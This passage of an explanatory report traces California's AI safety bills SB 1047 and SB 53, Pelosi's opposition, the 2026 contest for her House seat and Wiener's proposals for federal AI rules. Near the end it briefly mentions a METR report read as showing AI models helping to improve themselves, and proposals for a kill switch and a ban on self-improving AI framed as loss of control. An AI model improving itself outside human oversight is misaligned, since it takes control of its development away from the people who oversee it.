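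In SB 53, Wiener dropped most of the provisions the letters had attacked. The law neither requires developers to take reasonable care against critical harm nor bans the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, yearly independent audits, and rules for companies that rent out computing clusters. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation. Wiener calls the law a "transparency bill", according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026).

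SB 53 was still not easy to pass. In late August 2025, Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry and trying to win over Newsom, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 to 8, almost the same margin as for SB 1047, and this time Newsom signed the bill.

SB 53, which Newsom signed, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies. It takes no more account of where a system is used than SB 1047 did. Newsom had objected to all three features in 2024, so those objections were probably not decisive in his veto of SB 1047, unless the working group had changed his mind. The biggest difference between the bills was the burden on developers, which both the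 members and the industry had complained about.

Newsom's veto and his working group are enough to explain most of SB 53's shape, and Wiener had to write a bill the governor would sign whether or not Lofgren and Eshoo approved. SB 53's resemblance to what the two members had asked for shows that their stated support for parts of SB 1047 was compatible with a real law, but not that they helped design it.

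None of the seven critics still in Congress appears to have campaigned against SB 53. Khanna praised it before Newsom signed it, and the others do not seem to have taken a public position by then. Their silence is hard to reconcile with the advice that California should leave this subject to Congress, because SB 53 regulates the same companies over many of the same dangers.

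## Wiener, Pelosi and the 2026 race for her seat

When Pelosi criticised SB 1047 in August 2024, people in California politics already expected Wiener, the bill's author, to run for her seat. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that month that he would probably do so once she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine, a Democratic party organizer. Some of his supporters therefore suspected that Pelosi's statement was motivated by the contest for her seat and not by concerns about AI. Christine Pelosi was not Wiener's main opponent when the race took place in 2026.

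### From the launch to the election

Wiener entered the race on 22 October 2025, before Pelosi, then 85, had said whether she would seek a 21st term. Bloomberg Government's *Prominent California Senator Makes Bid for Pelosi House Seat* (2025) reported that his announcement added to the pressure on her to step aside. On 6 November, Pelosi, who had represented San Francisco since 1987, announced that she would retire. The district gave Kamala Harris 82 percent of its presidential vote in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pelosi's Retirement Throws Open Race for San Francisco Seat* (2025), so the serious contest was among Democrats.

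Wiener looked like Pelosi's natural successor at first. Rob Bonta, the state attorney general, endorsed him on the day of her announcement. Even a hostile Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Meet Pelosi's inevitable replacement, the execrable Scott Wiener*, predicted that she would "almost certainly" back him too, on the grounds that the main alternative was Saikat Chakrabarti, who had caused her trouble as chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

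Pelosi instead endorsed Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, on 18 May 2026, two weeks before the primary. In California, candidates of all parties run on the same primary ballot and the top two go on to November, even if both are Democrats. Wiener was ahead by double digits and very likely to take one of the places. Miller (2026), in *Nancy Pelosi puts thumb on the scale in race for her successor*, thought Pelosi's support could help Chan take the other.

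On 2 June Wiener received about 41 percent of the vote and Chan about 29 percent, with Chakrabarti third. Pelosi's endorsement of Chan may therefore have hurt Chakrabarti most. Wiener was going to reach the top two anyway, so an endorsement could have kept Chakrabarti out only if it went to Chan. Pelosi does not seem to have given this as a reason, and it would not explain why she still backed Chan in the autumn, when Chakrabarti was out of the race.

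The party establishment was split between the two finalists. The Daily Wire reported that Chan had the support of organized labor, Senator Adam Schiff and two progressive groups, the California Working Families Party and Our Revolution. The state and city Democratic parties and several large unions endorsed Wiener.

Chan conceded on 4 November, the day after the election. Wiener was then leading by 55.5 percent to 44.5 percent in a partial count, according to *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026). The final margin may differ slightly.

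The candidates eliminated in the primary had won about 30 percent of the vote. Chan needed roughly 21 points of that, or 70 percent of it, to reach a majority in November. She gained about 15.5 points and Wiener about 14.5. More people vote in November than in June, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the eliminated candidates' supporters split almost evenly between the two. Pelosi may have got Chan into the final, but she did not persuade nearly enough of the remaining voters to choose Chan over Wiener.

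### Whether the succession explains Pelosi's statement

While SB 1047 was still before the legislature, Politico reported that some of Wiener's backers saw Pelosi's opposition as an early round in a fight between him and her daughter. Pelosi rejected this on KQED radio the day after the Assembly vote. "They don't know what they're talking about," she said of Politico, adding that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

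The theory that Nancy Pelosi opposed SB 1047 to help her daughter Christine had some basis. The bill was making Wiener, a likely rival of Christine's, nationally known, and its defeat would have deprived him of his most prominent achievement. Nancy Pelosi did not routinely oppose Wiener, and had stood beside him in 2018 to support his net neutrality bill. Her 2024 statement also contained little argument of its own, so people looked for another reason.

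But her position can be explained without reference to her family. Lofgren had written to Wiener nine days earlier, and the eight members had already asked for a veto. None of them represented San Francisco or had an obvious stake in who would represent it next. Pelosi also had a long record of caution about regulating technology companies, so she could be expected to dislike SB 1047 whoever had written it. In NOTUS's *The Race to Replace Nancy Pelosi Could Be All About Tech Regulation*, advocates of regulation complained that Democrats under her leadership had failed to pass rules for social media and moved slowly on antitrust bills. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said she had tried to satisfy both her members and her constituents with "as light a touch of regulation as possible".

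Pelosi's apparent silence on SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, also counts against the theory. By September 2025 Wiener was weeks away from entering the race, so another public attack on his work would have been better timed to hurt him than the one in 2024. This is only moderate evidence, because SB 53 was much milder and had fewer opponents for her to join.

Christine Pelosi did not run against Wiener for the House seat. A Hoover Institution commentary says that before 2025 people assumed she was the heir apparent, but that she is running for Wiener's state Senate seat instead. His term there lasts until 2028, so his election to Congress would open that seat two years early. By 2026, Nancy Pelosi had a family reason to want Wiener to win, but she endorsed his opponent, Chan. Family interest is therefore a poor explanation for that endorsement, though this does not show what Pelosi expected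 in August 2024, when her daughter would not say whether she was considering a run for the House.

Pelosi briefly explained her endorsement of Connie Chan in a video, saying, "I know and love this district. I know the Congress, and I know Connie" (Smith, 2026, *Pelosi Endorses Successor in Race for Her House Seat*). In those words, she did not criticize Wiener or mention AI.

Observers mostly attributed any grievance Pelosi had against Wiener to the timing of his launch. The Hoover commentary describes his offence as announcing two weeks before Pelosi said she was retiring, and adds that he was not a relative. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco and longtime Pelosi ally, told Politico that Wiener had assured him he would not announce before Pelosi made her plans public, according to The Daily Wire. Wiener called this a "fabrication" and said he had never made such a promise. Brown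 was supporting Chan, who was running against Wiener, so both men had an interest in their version of the private conversation.

There appears to be no evidence that the question of who would succeed Pelosi prompted her statement on SB 1047, or that the bill led her to endorse Chan. No account quotes an aide, a message or a conversation connecting the two. The argument for a link relies on motive and on her having opposed Wiener twice, but a quarrel over manners and a disagreement about technology policy could have arisen independently.

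Wiener has since spoken warmly of Pelosi. The San Francisco Focal's *Scott Wiener* (2026) reported that relations had grown tense during the campaign, but that the two met for about an hour in her Capitol Hill office after the election. Wiener called it "a really good meeting" and said he had "unending respect" for her. He said he would protect projects she had championed, including the Presidio park, a rail extension into downtown San Francisco and defences against rising seas along the waterfront. In the remarks about Pelosi that the article reports, he does not mention their disagreement over SB 1047. The article is unsigned and gives the wrong year for the bill's veto, so it is not a very strong source.

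### How AI became an issue in the race

Groups that wanted tougher rules for technology companies saw an opportunity as soon as Pelosi announced her retirement. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told NOTUS that an opening in Northern California was especially welcome. David Evan Harris, a technology policy scholar at Berkeley, said Pelosi was "out of touch" and that regulating AI was now very popular. He thought people in Washington had missed a growing split between technology executives and their mostly progressive employees.

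Branch was less sure that a new representative would be very different. The industry was based in and around the district, and he thought Pelosi had left her successor a "playbook" of being moderate on technology and as progressive as possible on everything else. Wiener's career partly contradicts this. He wrote the most contested AI bill in the country while representing San Francisco in the state Senate, and kept winning elections there.

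During the campaign, Wiener presented his California laws as models for the country. He told Mission Local (2026) that passing the state's net neutrality law had been a "brutal fight" with telecom and cable companies, and that he wanted federal rules on net neutrality, data privacy, social media and AI. He said California had a large influence when it acted, but "in an ideal world" the rules would be federal. This is consistent with his 2024 reply to Lofgren, in which he did not argue that states were the better place for such rules.

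The technology platform that Scott Wiener's campaign (2026) published in May went well beyond SB 53. It proposed:

- a federal body to oversee AI safety and security, under civilian control;
- a duty on the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to federal authorities and be honest about catastrophic risks;
- publication of complete "model specs", the documents in which a developer sets out how its model should behave;
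- a right for federal regulators to see anything that companies redacted from those documents as a trade secret.

Scott Wiener's campaign said in its platform, and repeated on its website, that "transparency is not enough" and that developers also had to meet minimum safety standards. This revived, as a proposed federal rule, the kind of safety duty that the members of Congress had most disliked in SB 1047.

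Although Pelosi and the eight members had accused Wiener in 2024 of regulating AI too much, Chakrabarti, one of his two main rivals for her seat, accused him of doing too little. In April 2026 Chakrabarti said that Wiener had worked with the AI industry to "water down" regulation in California. He said Wiener could claim to be regulating AI, which Wiener knew was popular, while the companies carried on "pretty much unchecked" (New India Abroad, 2026).

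AI became more prominent in the autumn. Pho's *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (2026) described how campaign workers who had once fielded general questions about AI had to prepare for more anxious ones. The change followed an Anthropic researcher's public outburst on 8 September, which spread alarm that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". In October, KQED's *San Francisco Is Ground Zero for AI* (2026) compared the candidates' ideas for regulation and reported that experts wanted federal guardrails.

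Chan also wanted to rein in AI, though she and Wiener disagreed about how. Voters in November therefore had no candidate who shared Pelosi's 2024 position. The result is weak evidence of what San Francisco thinks of SB 1047, because people could have chosen either finalist because of housing, foreign policy or personal loyalty and still expected their representative to support stricter rules for AI companies. It does show that writing the bill did not ruin Wiener in a district with many technology workers. If anything, the finalists' shared desire to restrain the industry suggests that they saw little to gain from defending it.

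### The money from Public First Action

Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation and receives much of its money from Anthropic, put more than $3 million behind Wiener, the largest known intervention by an AI group in the race. Citing Punchbowl News, Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, reported in October that the group was adding "another" $3 million. The total may be higher, because "another" implies earlier support and Chakrabarti had been complaining since April that a large political committee was backing Wiener.

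Press accounts describe the money as a gift to Wiener or his campaign. Federal law limits direct contributions to a tiny fraction of that amount, so the group must have spent the money independently, for instance on its own advertising. Candidates do not control independent spending, but they know who paid for it and can hope the group will spend more on them in the next election.

The sum was very large for the race. Zhou wrote that it could exceed everything going to Chan's own campaign, not counting independent spending on her behalf. One group, funded largely by one AI company, spent on a single race about three-quarters of the more than $4 million in industry money that Lovely had counted for Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna over their combined careers. Anyone who thinks the smaller sums compromised those members has at least as much reason to worry about this one.

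Chakrabarti called the support Wiener's "reward for doing their bidding". He had a point that the bills had been weakened, since Wiener had amended SB 1047 partly to satisfy Anthropic and SB 53 was milder still. But Wiener also needed legislators' votes and Newsom's signature, which gave him reasons to compromise unrelated to a future campaign. After the 2024 amendments, he told KQED that he was "not interested in passing a symbolic bill" and would refuse changes that made it weak. Most of the industry still wanted the amended bill defeated, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he was doing its bidding.

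Chakrabarti's phrase "the AI lobby" also covers groups with opposite aims. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, had pledged $100 million for the 2026 elections, according to NOTUS. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation said advocates of regulation were "up against a big war chest". The pledge covered races nationwide and is not evidence that the committee spent anything against Wiener. By November the committee would have had no obvious candidate to support in San Francisco, since Chan also wanted to restrain AI companies.

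Wiener dismissed the criticism. He said he had earned Public First's support by proposing AI rules and getting them enacted before any other American legislator, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Newly Elected California Congressman Scott Wiener Vows Push* (2026). That overstates his record, because Colorado passed a general AI law in 2024, more than a year before SB 53. He does have a good claim to the first major state law on the safety of frontier models. His answer plausibly explains why the group chose him, but it leaves open whether the money will influence him in Congress.

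His conduct since the election is mildly reassuring on that point. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report that many people read as evidence that Anthropic's models were helping to improve themselves. Wiener called it "very concerning" and proposed limits on research that would restrict Anthropic as much as any of its rivals. However, a company that already meets a proposed standard can gain when the law imposes it on competitors. A legislator can also criticize a company in speeches but accommodate it in the details of a bill, so Wiener's votes and amendments will be better evidence than his interviews.

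The money also probably did not decide the election by itself. Wiener had a double-digit lead in May and won the primary by about 12 points, months before the October spending.

### Wiener's programme for Congress

Wiener called for stricter AI regulation as 2026 went on. In February he still thought SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In May he added a regulator and minimum safety standards to his platform. After the election he told MIT Technology Review that he supported testing, audits, whistleblower protection and a kill switch requirement. By then he considered SB 53 insufficient, according to The San Francisco Focal.

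Wiener went further on 3 December, telling an Axios event that the new Congress should take "very strong action" on AI within its first 100 days, which would end around mid-April 2027. Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, reported that Wiener wanted a "real regulator", a cap on computing for AI research and training, and a block on AI systems that improve themselves. He said Congress could not "take a year or two to figure it out".

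| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Wiener's federal programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Existing state agencies | Existing state agencies | A new federal body under civilian control |
| Safety duty | Reasonable care against critical harm | None beyond transparency, reporting and whistleblower rules | Minimum safety standards |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | Required |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to stop copies they control | No requirement | A kill switch requirement |
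| Computing | A threshold for deciding which models the bill covers | The same use | A cap on research, development and training |
| Self-improving AI | No specific ban | No specific ban | Blocked until strong guardrails exist, if ever |

The cap on computing is the biggest departure from Wiener's earlier bills, since SB 1047 would have let a company that met its duties train a model as large as it liked. He wants computing to go mainly to consumer products and safety research, but has not given a figure for the limit in the main accounts of his proposal. Enforcing a limit would be difficult because the same chips can run a chatbot, train its successor or test its safety, so a regulator would need to know what companies were doing inside their data centres. SB 1047's rules for operators of large computing clusters might have been a start, but Wiener dropped them from SB 53.

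The reach of the block on self-improving AI depends heavily on how Congress defines the term. The San Francisco Focal describes the technology as AI that can build other AI without human involvement, and a ban on that would not affect most current research. Newsroom America's summary uses a looser meaning, in which AI "meaningfully contributes to its own advancement", so a ban could cover an engineer who uses a model to write code for the next one. Wiener calls self-improving AI "the definition of loss of control", which fits the narrower meaning better. Under either definition, officials would have to decide when ordinary assistance becomes illegal, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe their work as assistance.

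When Wiener described the strong federal agency he wanted, he pointed to legislation proposed by Khanna, who had signed the letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. Khanna's agency would license frontier models, which SB 1047 would not have done, so Wiener too has moved toward stricter regulation. Supporting such an agency does not commit him to every part of Khanna's bill, such as its criminal penalties. But the two men now agree much more than they did in August 2024, and Khanna has moved further than Wiener.

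Preemption could divide Wiener from other Democrats. He opposes broad federal preemption of state AI laws because, he says, states serve as laboratories. That position is compatible with a national standard based on SB 53 that sets a minimum and lets states go further, but not with the pause on state laws in the draft that Peters, another signer, co-sponsored in June. Wiener's objection to "broad" preemption leaves room for a deal in which a strong federal law replaces some state rules. Lofgren may be closer to him on this than she was in 2024, judging by her remarks at a House hearing in January.

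Wiener will have less power over these questions than he had in Sacramento, where he chaired the Senate's budget committee and could steer his own bills. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, notes that he arrives as a freshman and that his California record does not guarantee him influence over AI policy. He hopes to join a select committee on AI if Democrats create one, but such committees usually investigate and make recommendations, while the regular committees write the bills. He will therefore need the help of senior members, including Lofgren, who is seeking to lead the Science Committee.

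Wiener told MIT Technology Review that he was only "cautiously optimistic" about Congress. He cited its poor record on technology and the difficulty of getting a bill past President Trump, who has called fears of catastrophic AI risk a "hoax". He saw some hope in the newer members, whom he had described to Mission Local as part of "a growing chorus" for making technology serve the public.
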